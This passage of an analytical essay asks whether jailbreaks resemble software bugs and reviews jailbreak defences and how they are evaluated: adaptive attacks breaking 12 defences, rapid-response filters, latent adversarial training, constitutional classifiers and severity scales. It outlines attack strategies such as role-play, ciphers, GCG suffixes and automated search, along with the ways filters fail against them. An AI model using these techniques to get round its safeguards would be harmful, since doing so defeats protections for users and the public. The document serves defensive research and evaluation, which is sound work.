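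On cxxfilt, stack hashing with three names gave 595 groups for nine bugs, an overcount of 66 times. AFL's own method, which compares the code that ran, counted about 57,000. Stack hashes also erred in the other direction, since about 16% of them matched more than one bug. Here are five of the nine:

| Bug | Crashing inputs | Stack hashes | Hashes that also match other bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 31,103 | 362 | 19 |
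| D | 12,672 | 159 | 40 |
| E | 12,118 | 15 | 11 |
| H | 568 | 1 | 0 |
| G | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A tester who kept one crash per hash might have thrown away bug G. These figures come from one program, and the researchers left open whether other programs behave the same way. But *FirmReBugger* (2026) describes both errors in firmware, the software built into devices. An interrupt at the wrong moment can add a function to the chain and make one bug look like two, while cruder methods count two bugs as one.

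Newer methods reduce the problem but don't remove it. *GPTrace* (Herter, Ahlrichs and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to turn crash reports into lists of numbers, then groups the reports whose numbers are close. In a test on over 300,000 crashing inputs from 14 programs, with 50 known labels, it grouped them noticeably better than earlier methods. When several groupings score about equally well, GPTrace picks the one with the fewest groups. Herter and colleagues reason that a bug hidden in the wrong group will probably turn up again in a later round of fuzzing and fixing. *PatchIsland* (2026), a system that repairs software automatically, returns to defining bugs by their fixes. It writes a patch for one crash, tries it on the others in the queue and drops those it also stops.

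Some testers don't trace crashes back to defects. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026) counts crash signatures to measure how many bugs AI models can discover. Each signature consists of the type of fault and up to three function names, and a crash counts only if it occurs in three runs with the same signature. Finding the defect behind each crash would take manual work, which the paper describes as impractical for so many findings. Software testers can therefore also end up counting symptoms when AI finds crashes faster than people can examine them.

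Many failing inputs do trace back to a few defects, but tracing them takes more work than premise 5 suggests. With enough effort, software testers can determine which inputs share a defect. GPTFuzzer keeps a template if a judge counts the reply as a jailbreak, but no later step establishes whether one repair would stop two templates, because nobody has a minimal repair to try.

### A catalogue of flaws and a catalogue of mistakes

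Software engineers record vulnerabilities in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public catalogue that gives each known flaw in a product its own number. The server's missing check would get one number, however many exploits people wrote for it. CVE gained about 40,000 entries in 2024. A separate catalogue, CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration), lists types of mistakes, such as copying data without checking its size.

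Jailbreak families are usually compared with CWE's categories of software weakness, but their members are prompts, which correspond to exploits. Jailbreak research has no equivalent of CVE between these two levels, so there is no record of individual defects that each explain a set of prompts and that a developer can mark as fixed. Without such a record, testers can't tell whether a family of a thousand prompts reflects one flaw or several hundred.

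CWE is also less tidy than it seems when contrasted with jailbreaks. *Weaknesses Introduced During Implementation*, published by MITRE, the nonprofit that runs the catalogue, covers one part of it. Entries have three main levels of detail. A class is very abstract, a base entry is specific enough to suggest ways to detect and prevent the mistake, and a variant is tied to a particular language, technology or type of product.

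Path traversal is a base entry. A program should open files only in one folder, but the user supplies a file name that leads it somewhere else. Below this entry are sixteen variants named after the text of the input, with separate entries for '../filedir' and '..\filedir'. These variants look much like a jailbreak taxonomy that sorts prompts by spelling. The names do little harm here because the variants share a cause and mostly the same fix. The program can work out where the path leads and refuse anything outside the permitted folder, however the attacker wrote it.

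The CWE class "Improper Input Validation" is about as broad as mismatched generalization, and is just as little help in deciding what to change. CWE also has composites, which are vulnerabilities that arise only when two or more weaknesses are present together. MITRE notes that removing any one of those weaknesses eliminates or sharply reduces the risk. Peláez-González and colleagues fear that removing one weakness would not have the same effect on mixed jailbreaks.

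The list also keeps changing. MITRE added an entry for prompt injection in 2024, about two years after attackers and researchers began using the technique. Premise 2, that people derive their taxonomies from attacks they have already seen, is therefore largely true of software too.

### Searching for the same mistake elsewhere

A programmer who forgot one bounds check has probably forgotten others, and so have their colleagues. In variant analysis, engineers describe the mistake as a pattern, such as code that copies data using a user-supplied length without checking it first, and search the rest of the code for it. Naming a weakness helps them turn one discovery into a list of places to look, including places that no attacker has reached yet.

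Engineers who patch a vulnerability often don't search thoroughly enough for related flaws. In June 2022 Maddie Stone of Project Zero, Google's team for finding unknown flaws, reviewed the 18 vulnerabilities that attackers were known to have exploited so far that year before a fix existed. At least nine were variants of flaws that developers had already patched. In some cases the developers had blocked the path that the original exploit took but left the underlying flaw, and attackers reached it by another path. For the whole year, Google counted 17 variants among 41 such vulnerabilities.

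This closely matches premise 4's prediction for models, that a fix stops the reported attack but similar attacks still work. However, Stone could say what the developers should have done. She judged that better patches and tests could have prevented at least half of the 18 vulnerabilities. Someone reviewing a jailbreak can rarely identify the repair the developer missed.

The strongest support for premise 5 comes from removing a whole class of defects at once. In memory-safe languages such as Rust, the language checks the bounds, so a programmer can't forget to. Google began writing much of Android's new code in such languages and left most of the old code in place, because memory flaws are concentrated in new or recently changed code. By Google's figures, these flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024 and below 20% in 2025. The yearly number also fell, from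 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so the share didn't fall just because other flaws became more common.

Rust's protection against memory errors is incomplete because programmers can switch some of it off in marked blocks. In 2025, Google's engineers caught a buffer overflow in one such block shortly before release. Other kinds of flaw also remain, since bounds checks can't detect that a program is sending money to the wrong account.

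NIST compared the weaknesses of language models to SQL injection, which parameterised queries prevent. With these queries, a program gives the database its command and the user's text separately, so the database never reads the text as part of a command. But a language model has to read the user's text as language to be useful, and the instructions it should ignore are written in the same language.

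### Flaws without a faulty line

Some software vulnerabilities are more like jailbreaks than like missing checks. Log4Shell, discovered in 2021 in a widely used logging library, came from a feature that worked as its programmers intended. The library looked up certain references in the text it recorded, so an outsider who got the right text into a log could make the library fetch and run code. The first fix was incomplete, and within days the developers released another version that turned the feature off by default.

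They could do that because few programs needed the feature, whereas models can't do without the abilities that jailbreaks exploit.

Spectre, an attack published in 2018, can bypass even a correctly written bounds check. To save time, a modern processor predicts the result of a check and starts on the next instruction. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the result, but the discarded work leaves traces in its fast memory. An attacker can sometimes time later operations to infer secrets from data that the program was never supposed to read. This is a side channel, a leak through timing or some other physical effect. The fault lies in how processors had been built for decades. Repairs involved compilers, operating systems and new chips, and some slowed computers down.

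Thomas Dullien's *Weird Machines, Exploitability, and Provable Unexploitability* (2017) also offers an argument that exploits in general are open-ended. A programmer has in mind a machine with a limited set of valid states, but the real computer has many more. A bug can put the computer into a state with no counterpart in the intended machine, and the program's ordinary instructions then keep operating on data that makes no sense. Those instructions and that data together form what Dullien calls a "weird machine", which an attacker can program through further input. Nobody designed this machine or listed what it can do, so one bug may allow behaviour that its discoverer never imagined.

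Yet Dullien also proves that an attacker who can corrupt a program's memory cannot always exploit it. He considers an attacker who can flip one bit in the memory of a small program that stores secrets under passwords. The attacker can exploit the flipped bit if the program keeps its data in a chain of linked records, but gains no useful advantage if it uses a simple fixed table. The proof compares every state the attacker could cause with what the intended machine allows, so it requires somebody to have defined the intended machine.

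### What is missing in a model

Models have written rules. For example, Anthropic published a detailed list of the cybersecurity requests that Fable 5's classifiers should block or allow, in four categories from prohibited to benign. But a request's text alone isn't enough to apply the list. Much of the "high-risk dual use" category is everyday work for security professionals, and its legitimacy depends on who is asking and whether they have permission.

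Another rule depends on what other widely available models can do, whereas the server's check depends only on n. Anthropic wants to allow Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities that those models can find, and to block it from finding the ones they can't. The correct response to a prompt can therefore change when a competitor releases a better model.

The cause of a jailbreak is also hard to locate. The same weights produce harmful and harmless answers, and researchers who looked inside models found directions and patterns that influence refusal, not a broken part. But the filters around the model give developers an advantage that premise 5 leaves out. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that a harmful request has to get past several systems. A developer can therefore stop a jailbreak by repairing whichever layer is easiest, much as with a composite weakness in CWE.

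Fixes have side effects in both software and models, but those in models are harder to confine. Retraining changes weights that the model also uses for other tasks. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 further on ordinary, harmless instructions, and both models then complied with harmful requests more often. A separate classifier doesn't change the model, but it has to decide which ambiguous requests to block. Anthropic gave Fable 5's classifiers a wider "safety margin" than those of earlier models, so they block more of the dangerous requests but also more of the innocent ones. The bounds check needs no margin because it rejects exactly the messages that would do damage.

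In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company's program tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20 without checking the list's length, a defect known as a missing bounds check. Engineers traced the crash to that read and added the check.

The clearest difference may be in how fixes are verified. Most software patches come with tests but no proof, and Stone's figures show how often those tests are inadequate. Some properties, however, can be proved for all inputs, as with the server. A developer who retrains a model or adds a classifier can only measure how often a sample of attacks still works. The result depends on which attacks are sampled, and an attacker will choose others.

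Google has used a similar argument to explain why it doesn't want disclosure programmes for jailbreaks, saying that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) disagree. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, they write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The two positions may be closer than they look, because a filter that recognises a class of attacks can go into service quickly, while removing the tendency from the model itself could take years. The filter may be enough for users, who mostly care whether the attack still works.

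### Spam filters and help desks

Spam is in some ways a better comparison for jailbreaks than a buffer overflow, because a spam filter also has to judge meaning. The same newsletter can be spam to one person and welcome to another. Spammers also adapted when filters learned to recognise certain words. They misspelled the words, put the text into pictures or padded it with ordinary prose.

Email is still usable even though nobody has found the root cause of spam. Google says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. Providers continually retrain their filters and also use evidence that is harder for a spammer to change than the message, such as the sender's record and whether the sending server has permission to use the address. So a defender can do well against an adaptive attacker without a complete list of attacks or one repair that stops them all.

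How much this should reassure us about jailbreaks depends on what the attacker needs. Most spammers depend on volume, so a filter that lets through only one message in a thousand can ruin their business. The spam comparison therefore fits the mass production of scam messages quite well. It is too optimistic for harms such as weapons, where a person seeking instructions may need only one good answer.

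Social engineering, in which an attacker deceives a person, suggests another kind of repair. Suppose a caller tells a company's help desk that they are an employee who has lost their phone, and asks for a new password. The caller can vary the story endlessly, and the company can't patch its staff the way it patches software. Training helps a bit. Requiring staff to call back on the number in the company's records works better, because it takes the decision away from them. Like the bounds check, this stops the attack whatever story the caller tells.

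Anthropic has a similar approach in mind for high-risk cybersecurity work. It expects to block these requests until it can better limit access to known good actors. Such a control would verify the user's identity outside the conversation, so a persuasive cover story would not work. It would not help with requests the model should refuse from everyone, and a legitimate user could still misuse the access.

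### Rating severity without knowing the cause

Software engineers also separate the cause of a vulnerability from its severity. CWE classifies the cause, while the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10, based on factors such as how easily an attacker can reach the flaw and how much damage they could do. The same missing check in a web server and an offline calculator is classified as the same weakness but gets very different scores.

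The new jailbreak scales borrow this second half of the system. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Anthropic explicitly modelled its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale on CVSS. It worked on the draft with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scores on the scale's four axes (capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability) add up to a provisional level from 0 to 4, each meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops at level 0, however broad or easy the jailbreak is.

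Anthropic illustrates this with an imaginary jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell. In December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak with the same output would score zero. A jailbreak's level can therefore go out of date even if neither the model nor the prompt changes. By contrast, Log4Shell still has its original CVSS base score of 10, the maximum, because the base score measures the flaw and not what attackers could already do without it.

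In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own CVSS-style scale. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the scale grades jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria largely match three of Anthropic's axes. Neither scale requires a list of attack families or a theory of why jailbreaks work, so the industry can agree on which reports are urgent long before it agrees on a taxonomy.

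Even if everyone agrees on a scale, someone has to decide who applies it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers grade reports themselves, often by unpublished rules, and have an incentive to grade them low. They want an independent body to do the grading instead, modeled on CERT/CC, which has received reports of software vulnerabilities and coordinated fixes between companies since 1988. In July 2026, university researchers took a step in that direction with FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's existing process.

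A jailbreak's cause can affect its rating on Anthropic's scale in one way. Reviewers may raise the final level above the sum of the scores, though never lower it. One listed reason for raising it is that the jailbreak exploits "a fundamental capability that will take a long time to patch". To apply that rule, a reviewer needs at least a rough idea of why the jailbreak works and what it would take to stop it.

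## Whether fixes for known families stop searched attacks

According to premise 4, fixes aimed at the listed families leave other attacks working, as happened with the perplexity filter. But some fixes depend on a list of attacks much more than others.

Suppose people are sharing a role-play prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a poison. The developer can respond in three ways:

- block the known string, or a pattern that matches it and its close copies;
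- train the model or a filter on examples of role-play attacks, so that it learns to recognise the family;
- judge the content, by checking whether a request or reply concerns making a poison, however anyone phrases it.

Blocking strings is the weakest of these, because a program such as GPTFuzzer can write new versions of a blocked template. How well the other two work depends heavily on whether the attacker can respond to the fix.

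### Detectors trained on human-written attacks

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) tested premise 4 almost directly, using 3,900 human-written jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month of data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it weekly fixed most of this decline, even though the detector used its own past verdicts as labels. The retrained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks and flagged 0.1% of harmless requests, while a detector that was never retrained caught 95.8% of jailbreaks.

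Piet and colleagues then tested the detector on two kinds of searched attack that were missing from the training data, GCG suffixes and prompts from a method called AutoDAN (several methods share this name). The detector had kept up almost perfectly with ten months of human jailbreaks, but among the prompts that drew harmful replies, it caught only 14% of the GCG attacks and 10% of the AutoDAN ones.

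Piet and colleagues also built a monitor that tests a prompt's effect on the model. When a model gives a harmful reply, the monitor separates the disguise from the request and applies the same disguise to ten other harmful requests. If the model produces at least five kinds of harm, the monitor counts the disguise as a jailbreak. It caught 79% of the harmful GCG prompts and 51% of the AutoDAN ones without training on any attacks, but did somewhat worse than the retrained detector on human-written jailbreaks. Because it works only after the model has answered, it is better suited to alerting a developer than to preventing harm. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers did not know about either system.

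### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues reported testing 12 defences without that assumption. Most of the defences had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. The researchers attacked each one with whichever of four methods they thought most likely to break it: gradient search, an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning, a search in which a language model rewrites earlier attempts, or human attackers. In the reinforcement-learning runs, the attacker model received the methods section of the paper that described the defence.

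| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | 95% to 99% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | 71% for PIGuard, at least 90% for the others |
| Checks that rely on a secret | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case for Data Sentinel, 95% for MELON if the attacker knew its design |

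Training on known attacks did not help much against adaptive ones. MetaSecAlign let through 2% of the fixed attacks in a standard test but 96% of the adaptive attacks. Nasr and colleagues compare this with research on image classifiers, where training on attacks computed in advance also failed against attackers who adapted. Training worked there when it generated new attacks against the current model at every step.

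Nasr and colleagues tested only RPO and Circuit Breakers against jailbreaks, and the other ten defences against prompt injection. Prompt injection may be harder to stop because an injected instruction, such as one to send an email, need not look harmful. But the two jailbreak defences fared no better, with the adaptive attacks succeeding 98% of the time against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers.

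With no added defence, a standard fixed injection never worked on GPT-5 Mini, while the adaptive search succeeded in 75% of scenarios. With defences added, the fixed injection still never worked, and the adaptive search succeeded in 47% to 81% of scenarios, depending on the defence. A developer who tested only the fixed injection could not have told which defences helped.

The filters also reduced the share of harmless tasks that an assistant running on Gemini 2.5 Pro completed. PIGuard and Protect AI each cut it from 74% to 39%. PromptGuard cut it only to 72%, but the search succeeded against that filter 94% of the time.

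The search mostly used familiar techniques, including encodings, other languages and various disguises. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy, although they say they looked only briefly. If that is right, the fixes failed against new variants of techniques that any good list would include, and a longer list would not have helped. That would conflict with Premise 4, which suggests that fixes fail because attackers step outside the listed families.

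### People in the same test

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which over 500 people attacked AI assistants with prompt injections. Participants didn't know whether a defence was switched on, but they could watch the assistant's actions and see whether an attack had worked. At least one person succeeded in every scenario.

The automated search attempted 29 of the same scenarios, with up to 800 queries for each, and succeeded in 69% of them. Three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Comparing the search with the whole crowd favours the crowd, since many people worked on each scenario and the search had a single run. Still, a defence that excluded automated tools would have failed against people. Both the people and the search had feedback and could keep changing their attacks, which seems to matter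 more than whether a program writes them.

### One example of each strategy

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) suggested in *Rapid Response* that developers get better at fixing jailbreaks soon after they appear, instead of looking for a defence that resists every attack. They tested this with six attack strategies, including PAIR, ciphers, and conversations that escalate gradually. The defender saw as few as one successful example of each strategy. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations of it with other harmful requests, and the defender used these to update a filter.

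The best method was to fine-tune a filter model on the imitations. After one example per strategy, the success rate of attacks using the same strategies fell by a factor of more than 240. Peng and colleagues also held back a variant of each strategy, such as Morse code when the filter had trained on other ciphers. The success rate of these variants fell by a factor of more than 15. Much of the reduction came from the imitations, since the average success rate was 12% without them and about 1.3% with the full set.

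They also tried a fairly generous version of string blocking, in which a language model wrote a text pattern for each known attack and each imitation, and the filter rejected any prompt that matched one. After one example, this filter also cut success on the original strategies by a factor of more than 15, but it lost much more of its effect on the held-back variants than the fine-tuned filter did. All the methods increased refusals of harmless requests, and the fine-tuned filter increased them least.

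This is good evidence that a fix can generalize within a family. It is weaker evidence about searched attacks, even though PAIR was among the six strategies, because PAIR's prompts came from a fixed test set and PAIR could not revise them against the updated filter. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how the system responds may design attacks around it. They also note that rapid response suits harms that need a long series of exchanges, but may be inadequate where a single reply can do serious damage.

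The method has since gone into commercial use. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that Sangfor sells to protect its customers' AI systems. When staff confirm that a new threat has got through, they give AI agents a description of it and at least 30 examples. The agents write about 4,000 training conversations, check them and retrain the filter. This takes 16 to 24 hours, with about two hours of human work. It took 40 to 90 hours when people did it all. In two months the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on an attack in a little-used language because the models that write the training data are weak in such languages, so staff took over.

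Half the training conversations are harmless ones in the same style as the attacks, so that the filter doesn't learn to treat the style as dangerous. This made a big difference for role-play, where almost all the benefit of training was fewer false alarms. The original filter caught 97.4% of the harmful role-play conversations in the test but blocked 66.9% of the harmless ones. After the update, it caught 97.7% of the harmful conversations and blocked 1.7% of the harmless ones.

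But each family needed its own update. Ming and colleagues score the filter out of 100, deducting points for missed attacks and false alarms. On requests disguised in mathematical symbols, the filter started at 58.0 and reached only 68.7 after five updates aimed at other threats. An update for that disguise raised the score to 97.0. It also raised the score on a published attack of the same kind, which the agents had not trained on, from 77.3 to 92.4. So fixes helped much more against attacks in the same family than against other families, which supports premise 4. Ming and colleagues tested the filter on fixed sets of prompts, so their scores don't measure how long an attacker would need to get past the latest version.

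### Training on internal activity

Another approach avoids listing attacks at all. Every prompt affects a model's reply by changing its internal activity, so a developer can change that activity directly and train the model to stay safe anyway. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives a clear version of this method, called latent adversarial training. For a harmful request that produces activity h, the training uses the quantity

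log P(harmful reply | h + δ) − log P(safe reply | h + δ),

where δ is a disturbance added to the activity. Training alternates between two steps:

1. The program looks for the δ, within a size limit, that makes this quantity as large as possible.
2. It adjusts the model's weights to make the quantity smaller with that δ in place.

If the worst disturbance makes the harmful reply 100 times as likely as the safe one, the quantity is log 100, or about 4.6. If training reverses those odds, it falls to −4.6. The program looks for a new disturbance as the model changes, so this method is closer to the training that worked for image classifiers than training on a fixed collection of jailbreaks is. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) points out that it also avoids writing adversarial prompts, which takes a lot of resources and can never cover everything. The paper proposes a version that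 doesn't aim at a fixed harmful reply, so that the training covers a wider range of behaviour.

*Steering Beyond the Support* (ICML 2026) applies a similar idea to steering, which corrects a model's activity while it writes. The method generates disturbed states without any information about jailbreak strategies, and learns to push them back towards refusal while leaving harmless requests alone. On three models and six well-known jailbreak families, attacks mostly succeeded less than 5% of the time. This is evidence against a strong reading of premise 4, because the defence worked against all six families without having a list of them.

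However, the disturbances used in this training may not resemble what real prompts do to the model. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, report that models trained against adversarial attacks still fail when a request is simply translated or put into the past tense. They argue that such training protects a model well around its training examples but covers too little of the ordinary variety of language. They propose generating more varied prompts and disturbing the model's activity around each one.

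Defences that work on a model's internals can also fail against adaptive attacks. Circuit Breakers trains a model to divert its internal representations away from harmful output, and Nasr and colleagues broke it in every case. The newer methods have succeeded against six well-known attack families, but most of the 12 defences could once report similar results, so the newer methods need to be tested against adaptive attacks too.

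### Classifiers written from a policy

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-studied attempt to judge content (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, *Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). The researchers started with a written constitution that lists forbidden and permitted subjects. For chemical weapons, for example, it forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals and permits explanations of high-school chemistry. A language model wrote examples of forbidden and permitted requests and replies, and the researchers trained one classifier on inputs and another on outputs. The output classifier updates its estimate after every token, so it can stop a reply partway through.

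An early version guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a contest with rewards of up to $15,000. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to find a single jailbreak that would get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model gave. But this version also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a usable product.

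A later version of the classifiers raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more compute. The researchers tested it on chemical-weapons questions, using jailbreaks built from techniques kept out of its training data. The success rate fell from 86% without the classifiers to under 5% with them. The attacks came from a fixed set, and the contest participants had not attacked this version, so the result shows that the classifiers generalize to unfamiliar phrasing but does not show that they withstand an attacker who adapts.

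*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor to the company's earlier system. The new system takes less compute and judges each reply together with the request that led to it. A probe on the model's internal activity screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. The table compares the new system with an updated version of the old one. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets substantial answers to more than five of eight weapons questions.

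| System | Attempts by human testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Probe and larger classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The new system's savings are large, but its improvement in robustness is less certain. If it had the same rate of vulnerabilities as the old one, testers would expect to find 3.7 in 198,000 attempts, and would find at most one about 12% of the time. The tests of the two systems also used different questions and rewards. Even so, in about 1,700 hours, testers found no jailbreak that answered all eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model. The classifiers refused one ordinary request in 2,000.

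Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that expert testers using automated tools have nevertheless found universal jailbreaks for strongly defended systems, including an intermediate version of this one.

Some successful attacks also make the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a test of graduate-level science, using two attacks of a kind that had worked on the older classifiers. The model scored 74.2% normally, and 32.3% and 49% under the two attacks. An attacker who gets past the classifiers may therefore receive worse instructions, though the difference between the two attack scores suggests that someone could find an attack that reduces performance less.

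A filter that judges content still depends on a list. Its policy lists subjects instead of attack families, and the filter can miss a subject that nobody listed. Before its update, Sangfor's filter scored 21.6 out of 100 on undisguised messages containing misinformation about territorial claims, a subject missing from its training. A list of weapons is probably easier to complete than a list of disguises, but developers can't extend the method to every kind of harm without blocking many more harmless requests.

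Attack families are also still useful for training classifiers. Sharma and colleagues rewrote their training examples using translation, paraphrasing and known jailbreak techniques, and had a model generate more attacks from descriptions of such techniques. Adding more kinds of rewriting generally made the classifiers more robust.

### Raising the cost of an attack

Low success rates in static tests and high ones in adaptive tests can describe the same defence. Suppose a fix reduces the chance that any one attempt works from 20% to 0.2%. A static test that tries each request once will report 0.2%. An attacker who makes 800 independent attempts, the limit in Nasr and colleagues' search, will succeed on

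1 − 0.998⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 80%

of requests, and one who learns from the replies will probably do better. Yet the fix still has some value. The average number of attempts per success has risen from 5 to 500, so if the provider closes an account after 20 suspicious prompts, the attacker now needs about 25 accounts instead of one.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a large computing budget because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute track how many hours of work a jailbreak takes them. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about their work, Davies says they needed about ten minutes to jailbreak one model, using a public attack they already knew. A model released six months later took them over seven hours, but they had still broken every model they had tried.

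The time an attack takes also depends on the subject. For one model, the team needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Davies attributes most of the progress to deliberate investment, such as separate classifiers, and very little to models becoming more capable. FAR.AI later found large differences between leading models, which fits this explanation.

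None of the fixes described here removes the cause of the problem, as a bounds check does for a buffer overflow. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked before and after defensive instructions were added to the prompt. The defended model could still do what the attacker wanted, but the search had to find another wording.

Premise 4 is therefore true in that someone with enough time or computing power usually finds an attack that still works, but false if it means that other attacks work as easily as before. A fine-tuned filter can cover unseen variants of a strategy, and a content classifier can stop techniques it wasn't trained on. The premise is also wrong to place all of the difficulty in other families, since many fixes fail within the families they were designed for.

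### What a list of families is good for

A list of families works well for regression tests, which check that old attacks haven't started working again. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) explains that the benchmark JailbreakBench archives the actual attack prompts to give researchers a stable basis for comparison. The benchmark also accepts new adaptive attacks, because the archive alone would soon go out of date.

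A list of attack families also helps testers and trainers balance their coverage. But one or two examples may not represent a family, because success rates varied widely within families in *Jailbreak Foundry*.

Shared names make it easier to pass on what someone has learned. In Sangfor's system, the description of a technique guides the agents that write new examples, and the instructions for judging those examples go into a library in case the technique returns. Names also help with triage. If a new attack belongs to a family that the filter already covers, the developer can start with why this variant got through. Reports of attacks from families the automatic process handles badly, such as those in little-used languages, can go straight to a person.

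Testers cannot certify that a model is secure by covering every family on a list. Coverage shows which techniques they tried, but not how hard they tried or what an attacker could find with another thousand queries. Adaptive tests can't certify security either. As Nasr and colleagues put it, an evaluation can at most fail to show that a defence is broken. But a reader who knows the test's budget can at least judge how much that failure means.

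A useful test report therefore states these results separately. Here is a short, invented example:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| System tested | Model with input and output filters on; 100 harmful requests in biology and cyber |
| Families covered | 15 of 17 in the chosen taxonomy; no multi-turn attacks or images |
| Known attacks rerun | 6 of 2,000 worked (0.3%) |
| Harmless requests refused | 40 of 10,000 (0.4%), up from 30 before the latest fix |
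| Search budget | Two automated methods, up to 800 queries per request for each; 120 hours of expert work; testers knew how the filters were designed |
| Adaptive results, automated | At least one success on 31 of 100 requests; median of 240 queries among those successes |
| Adaptive results, expert | One universal jailbreak for cyber after 70 hours; none for biology |

The developer should not average the 0.3% and the 31% into one robustness score. It can compare the 0.3% with the next release's rate by rerunning the same 2,000 attacks. For the 31%, the testers need to run new searches against that release with the same budget, because replaying the 31 successful attacks would turn an adaptive test into a static one.
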